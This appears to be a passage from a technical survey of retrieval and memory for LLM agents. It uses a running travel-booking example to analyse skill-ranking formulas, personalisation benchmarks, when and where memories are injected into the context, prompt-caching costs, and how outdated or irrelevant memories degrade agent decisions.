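score = f_sem × (a + b × f_user) × (1 + c × f_comm) × f_comp × (1 − d × f_conf)
```

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_sem | cosine similarity between the request and the skill |
| f_user | user fit: cosine similarity between the user's embedding and the skill's |
| f_comm | 1 if user and skill are in the same community, 0.3 if they are in different ones, 0 if either has none |
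| f_comp | 1 plus a bonus for the skill's links to complementary skills |
| f_conf | total weight of the skill's conflict links, up to a maximum of 1 |

A standard clustering algorithm finds communities, which are groups of nodes with more links among themselves than chance would produce. The default settings are a = 0.3, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and d = 0.7.

For Maya's request, suppose book-cheapest-flight has a similarity of 0.80 and a user fit of 0.20, and belongs to no community. Plan-rail-trip has a similarity of 0.60 and a user fit of 0.90, and belongs to Maya's community. Neither has complements or conflicts, so f_comp is 1 and f_conf is 0 for both.

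```
book-cheapest-flight = 0.80 × (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.20) × 1.0 = 0.288
plan-rail-trip       = 0.60 × (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.90) × 1.2 = 0.410
```

Maya's preferences reverse the order, and the assistant plans a train journey.

If user fit lies between 0 and 1, user fit and a shared community can together make a skill's score at most 2.4 times that of an equally similar skill with neither. The first bracket then lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so a perfect fit doubles the score, and sharing a community multiplies it by another 1.2. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because cosine similarities rarely cover the whole range. If user fit varied only from 0.3 to 0.6 and every skill had a community, the largest possible advantage would be about 1.4.

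This kind of limit works well for tastes. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a favourite skill that has little to do with the request stays near the bottom of the ranking. If the formula added them, plan-rail-trip could score well on every request Maya made.

This formula doesn't enforce hard limits. A skill that Maya can't use should not appear at all, but it ranks first if it is similar enough to her request. PSGM's code has a step for checking tools and scenarios, but the checks are currently placeholders that let every skill through.

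A single embedding may also represent dislikes poorly. "Maya never flies" is about the same subject as the skill book-cheapest-flight, so it could raise that skill's user fit instead of lowering it.

### Penalties for conflicts that aren't there

A more basic fault is that the conflict penalty counts conflicts with skills the search did not return. In an appendix that follows the code, Zhang and colleagues define f_conf as the sum of all the skill's conflict links. Suppose plan-rail-trip has a conflict link of weight 1 to a skill for booking coaches, which is not among the candidates. Its score still falls to 0.410 × 0.3 = 0.123, so book-cheapest-flight, at 0.288, now ranks first.

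The penalty works no better when both conflicting skills are present. If a conflict link between plan-rail-trip and book-cheapest-flight penalises both, their scores fall to 0.123 and 0.086. They keep the same order, and an unrelated skill with a score of 0.15 moves ahead of both. A better method would pick the highest-scoring skill first and then penalise only the skills that conflict with it.

The bonus for complements has the same fault. A skill with many complementary links gets a higher score on every request, even if the search returned none of the skills it complements.

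### How much each part of PSGM adds

Zhang and colleagues tested PSGM on ETAPP, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks for 16 fictional users with detailed profiles. A language model marks each attempt out of 5 for personalisation, for initiative and for procedure, and the overall score is the total divided by 15. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when they removed or replaced parts of the memory.

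| Version | Personalisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No skill memory | 3.66 | 0.7006 |
| Graph without updates | 3.97 | 0.7406 |
| Flat skill store | 4.16 | 0.7558 |
| Graph without communities | 4.16 | 0.7571 |
| Graph searched with BM25 | 4.11 | 0.7592 |
| Full system | 4.23 | 0.7708 |

Most of the gain comes from having any skill memory. The full system scores 0.0702 higher than the version without skill memory, and a flat store without the graph provides 0.0552 of that. The graph adds the other 0.0150, which is less than a quarter of a mark out of 15. Turning off updates lowers the score by 0.0302, about twice as much as replacing the graph with the flat store. For a developer with limited time, keeping the skills up to date is therefore a better first step than building a graph of users.

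No version removes only user fit or only the conflict penalty, so the experiment can't show whether either helps. Removing communities eliminates nearly all of the graph's advantage over the flat store, but the results have no margins of error, and differences this small could be noise. In a separate blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts rated the full system above three others, with the largest lead on relevance to the user. Reinforcement learning also affects those ratings, so they are weak evidence about the ranking formula.

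### Reading the profile together with the request

PSGM calculates user fit without using the request, so plan-rail-trip gets the same fit score for Maya whether she is going to Lisbon or to New York. The reranker in SkillFeed, which Wang and colleagues released in August 2026, takes the user's profile, the request and the full text of a skill as input. Its training data pairs the same task with two different profiles that call for different skills. The negative examples are skills that match the task but conflict with the profile.

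SkillFeed can also search the bodies of skills for conditions that matter to a particular user, such as accepted payment methods, which short descriptions often leave out. It splits each body into passages, compares each with the request and profile, and combines the results:

```
score = 0.70 × best passage + 0.25 × average of best three + 0.05 × ln(1 + number found)
```

Suppose Maya pays only by bank transfer, and the search finds three passages in plan-rail-trip. One is about bank transfers and scores 0.8, and the other two score 0.5 each. The skill gets 0.56 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.78, mostly from the bank transfer passage, which is diluted less than it would be in an embedding of the whole skill. Searching passages instead of whole skills raised the share of requests with the right skill in the top ten from 90.0% to 91.8%, but lowered the share with it in first place from 75.1% to 73.9%.

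To test the system, the team built SkillFeed-Bench, which has 329 requests, each with a user profile, and a pool of 228,432 skills. The profile matters for 162 of the requests. The team made 77 of these by having a language model rewrite the profile of an existing case, and kept the new case only if the best skill changed. A language model chose the reference skills, and at least two people checked each one.

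Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the profile-sensitive requests rose from 42.6% with "task-only retrieval" to 63.0% with personalised retrieval. But the system that scored 42.6% received the profile too. It consisted of general-purpose models without SkillFeed's training, so the difference mostly measures the training. A fairer comparison uses SkillFeed's trained models with and without the profile:

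| Requests | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Profile-sensitive (162) | 44.4% | 63.0% |
| of which, rewritten profiles (77) | 2.6% | 37.7% |
| Profile-insensitive (167) | 83.8% | 83.2% |

These percentages correspond to 72 correct answers on the sensitive requests without the profile and 102 with it. Of the 30 additional correct answers, 27 came from the requests with rewritten profiles. On the other 85 requests, the profile raised the number of correct answers from 70 to 73.

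The 2.6% score is so low partly because of how the team built these cases. A system that ignores the profile gives the same answer to both versions of a task, so if it gets the original right, it must get the rewritten one wrong. The result shows that SkillFeed can use a profile with almost no harm to its results on requests where the profile is irrelevant, but it still chose the wrong skill for 48 of the 77 rewritten profiles. How much it would help real users depends on how often their circumstances change the right answer.

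### Counting past choices

A profile contains only what someone has written down. Maya may use the same rail-booking service every time without ever saying that she prefers it. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, June 2026) describes the Local Harness, a system that learns such habits from counts of past choices.

A language model first assigns the request to a domain, such as travel. A small program on the user's computer then picks a skill from that domain based on how often each has satisfied this user. Finally, the model checks whether the request names a particular skill. If it does, that skill replaces the program's choice.

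The simplest version picks the skill with the highest success rate. The other version uses a bandit, a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each skill's estimated success. Gan and colleagues' bandit also takes account of the wording of the request. Without that part, and with the bonus at its default strength, the calculation is roughly:

```
score = successes / (attempts + 1) + 1 / √(attempts + 1)
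```

If plan-rail-trip has succeeded in four of five attempts, it scores 0.67 + 0.41 = 1.07. Book-cheapest-flight, which the assistant has never tried, scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the assistant keeps choosing the train. If the next train trip goes badly, plan-rail-trip falls to 0.57 + 0.38 = 0.95, and the assistant suggests a flight next time.

Gan and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated users, each making 500 requests that called for one of 60 skills. One in ten requests named the skill. Some users had a fixed favourite skill in each domain, while others had mixed tastes. For the second group, the right skill varied randomly around those tastes, so even knowing them perfectly would leave many errors. The table gives accuracy on new requests with GPT-5.2.

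| How the agent chose | Fixed favourites | Mixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with no history | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Model, shown the success counts | 64.8% | 38.6% |
| Model, shown the bandit's preferences as percentages | 53.1% | 35.0% |
| Success rates, with model for exceptions | 86.8% | 43.0% |
| Bandit, with model for exceptions | 86.9% | 47.3% |

The statistics helped far more when a program acted on them than when a model read them. To find out why, Gan and colleagues compared the choices of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with the percentages in its prompt. On requests that named no skill, it chose a skill other than the user's top one 87% of the time. A strict instruction to follow the percentages lowered this only to 69%. The model was right in 41% to 46% of cases when it chose the top skill and in 12% to 17% when it didn't. Newer models may follow such a rule more reliably, but an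 ordinary program can choose the largest of six numbers.

This advantage depends on how many requests hint at the right skill. Gan and colleagues also replaced some requests with ones that described what the right skill could do without naming it. When a third of the ordinary requests contained such a hint, the bandit version scored 50.8% and Qwen3-30B alone scored 48.6%. When all of them did, the bandit version scored 62.5% and Qwen3-30B alone scored 93.4%. Counts of Maya's past choices can therefore help when she asks "Book me a trip to Lisbon", but with "Plan a train trip to Lisbon" she has already stated what she wants.

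### New users

A system that learns from a user's behaviour has no data on a new user, which researchers call the cold-start problem. PSGM handles this case safely. If Maya's user fit and community score were the same for every skill, multiplying by them would not change the order, and she would get roughly the results of an ordinary search.

This is harder for the Local Harness, because each user starts with no counts. Its simulated users made about 50 requests in each domain. If Maya takes one trip a month and makes one request for each, she would need about four years to make 50 travel requests. But less data may be enough for most of the benefit. *PersonaFactor* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's answers improved rapidly with the first few items of a user's history and then levelled off.

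The assistant can also ask the user about their preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses complete profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences go together. For a new user, the system picks the most informative questions and uses the answers to predict the preferences it didn't ask about. In one of the paper's examples, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Similarly, if Maya says that she avoids early starts, the assistant might guess that she also avoids overnight trains. Even a simple linear model of these connections did much better than an agent trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions.

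That method needs data from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) proposes using a language model's general knowledge instead. The model guesses how the user weighs things such as price against comfort, based on whatever is known about them. The system then adjusts the guess as the user makes choices.

A new user can also benefit from skills based on other people's histories. *CRAFTS* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2027) groups users with similar histories, summarises each group's preferences as a skill, and retrieves the two most relevant skills for each recommendation. These skills helped users whose histories were not used to create them.

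However, a model may need training before it can use borrowed preferences well. Feng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to predict which of 20 items a user would choose next. Before training, the retrieved skills lowered its accuracy from 24.2% to 22.4% on music and from 27.4% to 25.3% on musical instruments, but raised it from 42.1% to 46.5% on films. After the model was trained on examples of how to apply them, the skills helped in all three categories.

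### Changed tastes

The more evidence a system has about a user's old tastes, the longer it takes to adapt to new ones. Suppose book-cheapest-flight has succeeded on 45 of 50 trips, and then Maya stops flying. If plan-rail-trip has a success rate of 50%, a system that picks the skill with the highest rate will suggest 41 more flights before it switches. If it counted only the last ten attempts, it would switch after at most six.

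Gan and colleagues simulated changing preferences by giving every user new tastes halfway through the 500 requests. With Qwen3-30B, the version based on success rates finished with an accuracy of 29.6%, compared with 42.2% when tastes stayed the same. For the bandit version, the figures were 41.6% and 45.6%. When a skill that the bandit used to favour starts to fail, its score drops and the uncertainty bonus leads the bandit to try other skills.

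Forgetting old evidence quickly can also lead to errors, because a single choice may have had a temporary cause. If Maya flies once because of a rail strike, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she now prefers flying. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should select which comments from explicit feedback to write into a skill for reuse in later requests. "Book something faster this time" applies to one trip, while "I always need a seat by the window" probably belongs in the skill.

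### Preferences inferred from popular behaviour

People also make choices that have little to do with their own tastes. Maya may have booked a hotel because her colleagues were staying there, or because it was at the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues call this conformity, and the model they use to provide the personal reward during training is meant to separate it from real interest.

That model learns two embeddings for each user from records of who chose what, one for interest and one for conformity. The interest embedding is meant to give more weight to unpopular items and the conformity embedding to popular ones, on the assumption that choosing an obscure night train reveals more about a person than choosing the best-selling flight. A further penalty discourages the two embeddings from overlapping. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this guarantees that the embeddings truly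 separate interest from conformity.

It may not work as intended. In the paper's formula, the popularity weight is only an added constant, so it has no effect on what the embeddings learn. If the code follows the formula, popularity plays no part in separating them. The ablation results are also odd. Turning off the whole preference model removes both the interest part and the conformity part, yet it lowered the overall ETAPP score less than removing either part alone. The score fell from 0.7708 to 0.7604 without the preference model, to 0.7188 without the interest part, and to 0.7214 without the conformity part.

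PSGM's search doesn't use the separated embeddings, and its community term can bring group habits back into the score. Suppose most people in Maya's community fly, so that book-cheapest-flight belongs to her community and plan-rail-trip belongs to a different one. The score for book-cheapest-flight rises to 0.346, and the score for plan-rail-trip falls to 0.363. The train still ranks first, but the flight would rank first if Maya's user fit for the train were 0.8 instead of 0.9.

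## When and how retrieved memories enter the context

Once a search has ranked the memories, the harness must then decide when to put them in the context, where to put them and how long to keep them there. These choices can greatly affect how much the memories help. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, delivered the same 65 pieces of advice to an agent in two ways. One raised its success rate by 16 points and the other by 7.

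### Four times to retrieve

| Timing | Source of the query | What the model sees | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start of a session | the user, the project or the first task | the same memories throughout | anything that becomes relevant later |
| At each user message | the message, often rewritten to include recent conversation | a new bundle for each message | needs that arise while the agent works |
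| Before every decision | the agent's latest reasoning or tool result | a bundle matched to the current step | memories worded unlike that step |
| When the model asks | a query the model writes | only what it asks for | anything it doesn't think to ask for |

Loading memories at the start works well when they affect everything, as Maya's home city does. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that the agent then sees its constraints from the first step, before it can break them. Coding agents often load a file of project rules this way, without a search.

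In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the material a coding agent needs to read depends mostly on the project, so a system can select it once and reuse it. Their agent solved 64.6% of tasks with material selected in advance, 59.6% with the best system that searched again for each task, and 44.4% with no memory. Maya's requests probably vary more than tasks within one codebase, so a fixed selection would suit her less well.

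Searching at each message works for ordinary conversation, but it can miss memories that become relevant partway through a task. Suppose the assistant is planning the Lisbon trip and discovers that a strike has cancelled the last connection. A record of how it handled an earlier strike would help, but the search missed it because Maya's message didn't mention strikes. A search before the next decision could find it, because the query would now include the cancellation.

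*Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise that requires less retrieval. The harness loads general plans and examples at the start, then searches again only when a tool call fails, using the name of the failed function to find advice.

When the model searches for memories itself, as with SkillDAG's graph, it can also revise a poor query. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a library of 34,198 skills. A single embedding search using the task description found 38.1% of the needed skills in its top three results. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56.8% with the same kind of search when it wrote its own queries and inspected the results.

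Many systems add memories to the context at more than one point. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code loads its rules file at the start and searches other files as needed.

### The cost over 40 decisions

Suppose the harness uses the limits from Graph-of-Skills, eight skills and 12,000 characters. At four characters per token, a full bundle is about 3,000 tokens. If the harness adds a new bundle before each of 40 decisions and leaves the old ones in the history, the context holds 120,000 tokens of bundles by the end. The model also rereads the earlier bundles at every decision:

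```
left in the history = 3,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 2,460,000 tokens read
replaced each time  = 3,000 × 40                 =   120,000 tokens read
```

Replacing the bundle keeps only 3,000 tokens in the context, and loading a single bundle at the start gives the same totals. Searching at each user message falls in between. With four messages and ten decisions after each, the bundles left in the history take up 12,000 tokens at the end, and the model processes 300,000 bundle tokens in total. Retrieval on request can use far fewer tokens. If the model retrieves one 600-token skill and the skill stays in the context for the last 30 decisions, the model processes 18,000 skill tokens in total.

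These totals ignore prompt caching. The service running a model can save the work of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. Because the model processes each token in light of the tokens before it, the service has to process everything again from the first difference onward, including text that hasn't changed.

*Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) counts a cached token as 10% of a new one. The table applies that rate to the 40 decisions. It assumes the rest of the history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per decision, and it ignores any extra charge for saving text to the cache.

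| Delivery | Bundle tokens read | Cost including history, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One bundle at the start | 120,000 | 132,700 |
| New bundle after the history, removed after each decision | 120,000 | 238,000 |
| New bundle each time, all left in the history | 2,460,000 | 472,000 |
| New bundle before the history, replacing the previous one | 120,000 | 940,000 |

Replacing a bundle of memories at the start of the prompt costs about twice as much as leaving every bundle in place, even though the model reads far fewer tokens. Each replacement makes the service reprocess the whole history. A harness that retrieves fresh memories at every decision should therefore put them after the history. Leaving every bundle in place is affordable for a while, but it uses up the context window and gives the model more text to search through.

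### The timings compared on the same tasks

Edy and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ways to inject memories. Their agents practised in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The system kept a piece of advice only if an agent that had failed a task then succeeded three times in a row with that advice. It then merged the advice into 65 items, about 3,100 tokens in all. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 168 new tasks five times with each injection method.

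| Delivery | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.3% |
| Five items before each decision, then removed | 48.5% |
| Five items before each decision, kept, with repeats | 50.0% |
| Five items before each decision, kept, without repeats | 54.3% |
| Five unseen items before each decision, kept | 56.0% |
| All 65 items before each decision, then removed | 51.5% |
| All 65 items once, at the start | 60.2% |

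Keeping retrieved items in the history worked better than removing them, and repeating them reduced the benefit. Edy and colleagues conclude that advice helps most when it persists. Persistence can't fully explain the last two rows, because in both the model could read all 65 items at every decision. The position of the advice may matter more. In the best version, the advice stayed in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, and didn't interrupt the work.

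Interruptions can cause small models to make more errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to number each record in a long list. The model made no counting errors without interruptions, but lost count in all 20 runs when irrelevant text appeared before every record.

The choice of search made little difference in AppWorld. Retrieving five random items gave 51.7% success, which was not significantly different from the 54.3% for embedding search. Making a separate model call to write each query reduced success with BM25 from 52.0% to 44.2% and nearly quadrupled the cost. This seems to conflict with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, but most of the 65 items here were useful somewhere in AppWorld, so a better query could help little, whereas nearly all of the 34,198 skills in the Claude Opus 4.6 test were irrelevant to any given task.

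If all the relevant advice fits in a few thousand tokens, loading it once at the start is a good default. A large skill library won't fit in the context, though, and Edy and colleagues didn't test an agent that chooses when to request advice.

### Loading skills in stages

With a large library, the harness can first show the model only the skills' names and descriptions, as in the SKILL.md standard. The model then calls a tool to read the body of a relevant skill, and opens attached files only when a step requires them. Maya's assistant would see four descriptions, then read plan-rail-trip. If that skill had an attached list of minimum connection times, the assistant would open it only for a journey with a change of trains.

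The same approach can work within one long skill, but each request for more text requires another call to the model, which rereads the prompt. In simplified form, Nakasuji's calculation for a single-step task is:

```
saving = Σ (1 − pᵢ) × sᵢ − extra calls × rest of the prompt
```

Here sᵢ is the length of an optional section and pᵢ is the probability that a task needs it. Suppose plan-rail-trip has three optional sections of 600 tokens each, and the rest of the prompt is 5,000 tokens. If each section has a 10% chance of being needed, leaving them out saves 1,620 tokens per task on average. The agent makes an extra call on 27% of tasks, which adds 1,355 tokens when averaged over all tasks, so the net saving is 265. If the probability rises to 20%, staged loading adds 1,000 more tokens per task than it saves.

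Staged loading helps more on longer tasks because the agent would otherwise reread unused sections at every decision. In ScienceWorld, Nakasuji used a skill of about 6,100 tokens with 16 procedures, only one of which applied to each task. Loading sections on request reduced the input cost by 62.5%, with cached tokens counted at 10%. In ALFWorld, where the skill was only 1,100 tokens long and agents needed its procedures repeatedly, the saving was 12.6%, and the agent's longer outputs offset most of it. On SearchQA, a set of single-step questions, strongly encouraging the model to load sections increased input by 48.4%. Nakasuji detected no difference in the quality of the results, but the tests can't rule one out.

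*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved Claude Code's instructions for code review and checking into skills that the model can load when needed. This and other simplifications removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding tests.

### Does the agent ask for what it needs?

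Staged loading fails if the agent never opens the skill. In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, gave coding agents its documentation as a skill. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* reports success rates of 79% for the best version with a skill and 100% with AGENTS.md, a file that was always in the context. That file was an index to the documentation, so the result mainly supports keeping a good index in the context and doesn't show that the harness should inject every page.

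The wording of a skill's description can determine whether an agent loads it. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), agents that were not told to load a skill never opened it in 75 attempts on one benchmark. They opened another version, which an automatic prompt optimiser had produced with a new description, in 60 of 75 attempts. When the prompt told agents to load the skill, loading it on request used 6–7% more input tokens than keeping it in the context, because it required an extra call.

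Liu and colleagues measured how skill loading affects success on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% when told to load all the skills written for a task, 51.2% when it could choose, and 43.5% when the list also contained irrelevant skills. It loaded all the right skills in only 49% of runs when free to choose, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were present. The gap between the first two pass rates is only three or four tasks, so it could be noise.

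Loading a skill doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. Kimi K2.5 loaded skills in 86% of runs when free to choose, compared with 62% for Claude, but its pass rate was about the same whether it chose freely (38.9%) or was told to load everything (38.5%). *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that on 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others.

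Sometimes an agent seems to ignore a memory that never entered its context. Zhang, Song and colleagues gave Claude Code the same rules in files with different names. It followed them in 32 of 36 runs when the file was called CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when it was called AGENTS.md, which Claude Code didn't load automatically. Developers should check that a memory was in the context before rewriting it.

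### Anthropic's memory tool and context editing

Anthropic's memory tool, launched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, gives the model a folder of files that lasts between conversations. The model can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. The developer's software carries out these commands, so the developer controls where the files are stored. To address the risk that the model won't check its memories, the service adds an instruction to every prompt when the tool is on. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, the instruction tells Claude to view its memory folder before doing anything else, and to save its progress because the context might be reset at any moment.

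Maya's assistant would therefore start by listing its files. It might see one called maya-home-city and open it before planning the trip. This combines a fixed first step with retrieval on request, and it depends on descriptive file names.

The companion feature, context editing, removes old tool calls and results when the context approaches a size limit. If the assistant has read twenty timetables, it can save the best connection to a memory file before the harness clears them. Clearing early text also invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, so clearing many results at once requires less reprocessing than removing them one by one.

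Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the memory tool and context editing together improved performance by 39% over the baseline on an internal set of complex, multi-step search tasks. Context editing alone improved it by 29%. If both are relative gains, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08), so most of the benefit came from clearing old text. The announcement doesn't give the scores or the number of tasks, and the test measured performance on long searches, not whether Claude remembers a user from one month to the next. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context.

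### Order, dates and sources

The model can judge a retrieved memory only by the text the harness gives it. "Maya lives in Lyon" and "Maya moved to Porto" both look current without dates. A harness could present them like this:

```
Memories about Maya, oldest first:
[14 January, stated by Maya] Maya lives in Lyon
[6 November, stated by Maya] Maya moved to Porto
[2 December, guessed from one booking] Maya prefers morning trains
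```

The dates show which city is more recent, and the sources separate what Maya said from what the assistant guessed. Engram gives an example of a more detailed note, which names the current document and the one it replaced, gives the date of the change, and lists what stayed the same. This lets an agent open the right document and identify which parts of the old one still apply.

The order of material in the context can matter too. Anthropic says its earlier models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start, and sometimes needed them repeated. Putting the newest fact last would have suited those models, but developers should retest the order when they change models.

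Labels don't guarantee that the model will act on them. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the rules file stated which rule had the highest priority, but no run in any harness obeyed it. They recommend recording which version of each file the agent received. Without that record, a developer investigating a wrong booking can't tell whether the assistant ignored the Porto fact or never saw it.

### Condensing memories into evidence

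Another option is to have a second model work through the retrieved memories first and pass on only what the question requires. MemChain, described by Ma, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemChain*, does this with a small trained model, Qwen3-4B. It receives the question and up to 24 retrieved memories, then writes four things in order:

1. a plan of what evidence the question needs, including whether it concerns the present or the past
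2. a trace, which links the relevant memories and notes where one updates or contradicts another
3. a list of actions: keep, drop, merge or shorten memories, or add something that follows from them, such as a duration
4. the final evidence, with each statement citing the memories that support it

MemChain passes only the final evidence to the reader. For "Where does Maya live?", it might reduce the two facts to "Maya lives in Porto, having moved from Lyon", with citations to both.

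The model was first trained to imitate 5,882 examples written by a teacher model, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and well-supported evidence. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, MemChain answered 69.8% of LoCoMo questions correctly using an average of 143 tokens of evidence. SimpleMem, the best competing system, scored 63.7% and used 3,491 tokens.

Removing the trace from the output lowered accuracy most, to 55.8%, while removing the plan lowered it to 63.6%. A prompted but untrained version scored 49.4%, so asking a small model to summarise the search results isn't an adequate substitute for training. A larger untrained model might do better.

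The 143 tokens don't include those MemChain uses to read all the candidates and write the plan, trace and actions. MemChain also can't recover a memory that the search missed, and condensing can remove background that the user didn't explicitly ask for. For example, a preference for quiet hotels may seem irrelevant to "Find me somewhere to stay in Lisbon", but it matters when choosing the hotel. On LongMemEval-S, MemChain averaged 68.4% with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 59.8% for Mem0. But on questions about the user's preferences, MemChain scored 46.7% and Mem0 scored 63.3%.

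### Training models to use notes

Engram's study, published in November 2026, trained the agent that reads the notes, while a separate agent wrote them. The three collections were a synthetic law firm's documents, totalling about 100 million tokens, an office-supplies company's data warehouse, and Engram's own internal workspace. The study trained Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3-Flash on answering questions, with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for cost.

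The gains of 7 to 20 points are impressive because the untrained agents had the same notes and a prompt that Engram had already optimised. Training cost 5–30% as much as building the notes, and a trained model still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. But Engram has a commercial interest in memory systems. It also tested the models on new questions about the collections they had trained on, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those collections.

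In the CRAFTS experiments, too, a small model needed training before it could use retrieved skills reliably.

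## How a retrieved memory can make a decision worse

A search sometimes returns bad memories, and an agent may then do worse than it would with none. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested ExpeL, a system that stores general rules drawn from past tasks. ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate in ALFWorld from 70.4% to 88.0%, but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

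### An obsolete fact beside the current one

If Maya's assistant retrieves both the Lyon fact and the Porto fact, it has the right answer in its context but may still choose the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often models make this mistake, using a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For example, an early statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd.

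One experiment used two contexts of four statements for each of 74 questions. The first contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The second was the same, except that the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Both prompts included an explanation of the numbering.

| Model | Correct without the obsolete fact | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 | 33 of 74 |
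| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

All 50 errors gave the obsolete answer. The current fact was visible throughout and the number of statements never changed, so neither a failed search nor a longer context can explain the drop.

However, age may not be the only reason the models answered with obsolete facts. Many of those facts were true in the real world, while the replacements were invented, so the models' training supported the wrong answer. Maya's address would not be in a model's training data, so the model might handle her two addresses better. Repeating the test with made-up people would show whether training contributed to the errors.

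Both models are also small. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a harder problem, in which a long chat history only implies that a fact has changed. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 35%. When the user asked for help with something that depended on the fact, only 71% and 29% of their answers, respectively, took the change into account. So in at least 21% of cases, Gemini recognised the change when asked about it but didn't apply it.

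Changes were harder still to recognise when they made a different remembered fact out of date, as when a broken leg rules out cycling to work. Gemini recognised 69% of these changes and GPT-5.4 recognised 9%. Maya's move could similarly invalidate a memory about her usual departure station, even though she never mentioned the station again. The benchmark has no version with the old fact removed, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from that fact.

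Dating retrieved statements is the obvious remedy, but it evidently depends on the model being able to apply such labels. In Murshed's *StaleBench* (2026), contamination lowered two reader models' scores by 65.6 and 29.5 points, and showing each statement's year nearly eliminated the loss. But in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), telling small models to use the most recent dated line raised accuracy only from 62.9% to 65.4%, while retrieving only current facts gave 84.2%. In the swap experiment, Qwen2.5 failed on more than half the questions even with numbered statements and an explicit rule.

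In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), ranking every memory by date cut the rate of outdated answers from 36.1% to 0.8%, but the model attempted only 72 of 130 questions. Recent statements about other subjects had probably pushed the ones it needed out of the context.

### Irrelevant memories

Maya's store holds six memories, so a search for the top six returns all of them, including book-cheapest-flight, even when she has asked for a train. The assistant might then spend time comparing airfares, or even book a flight.

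Poikarayil and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 on 26 questions for which the history contained no obsolete fact. It answered all of them correctly when the search returned about four statements, and 23 when it returned about 34. This drop was far smaller than the effect of one obsolete fact. Irrelevant skills did more damage to Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench.

In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieving more records helps. They gave 40 shopping tasks, each with six linked steps, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models could learn about earlier steps only through a memory system, which returned up to three records at a time. On average, they completed 23.8% of steps without memory, 31.6% with Mem0 and 31.1% with a system called Hindsight. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no reliable gain.

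A third system, Acontext, retrieved the most records, but the models' answers drew on them least, and its small benefit could be due to chance. Acontext stores general descriptions of skills, including two built-in ones unrelated to the user's shopping. However, the study measured use mainly by how many words an answer shared with the records, which understates the use of general advice. The study is good evidence that the number of records retrieved is a poor measure of a memory system, but it doesn't prove that the extra records did harm.

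Returning fewer items is a reasonable way to keep retrieved memories from making decisions worse. Xia and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two or three focused skills helped most, four or more added little benefit, and comprehensive documentation lowered scores.

### Copying a past episode, mistakes included

Suppose the assistant once booked Maya on a trip to Lisbon with a seven-minute change, and she missed her connection. The stored record contains only the description "Planned Porto to Lisbon by rail" and a list of the trains, with no mention of the missed connection. Her next request for Lisbon matches that record almost exactly, so the assistant plans the same trains again.

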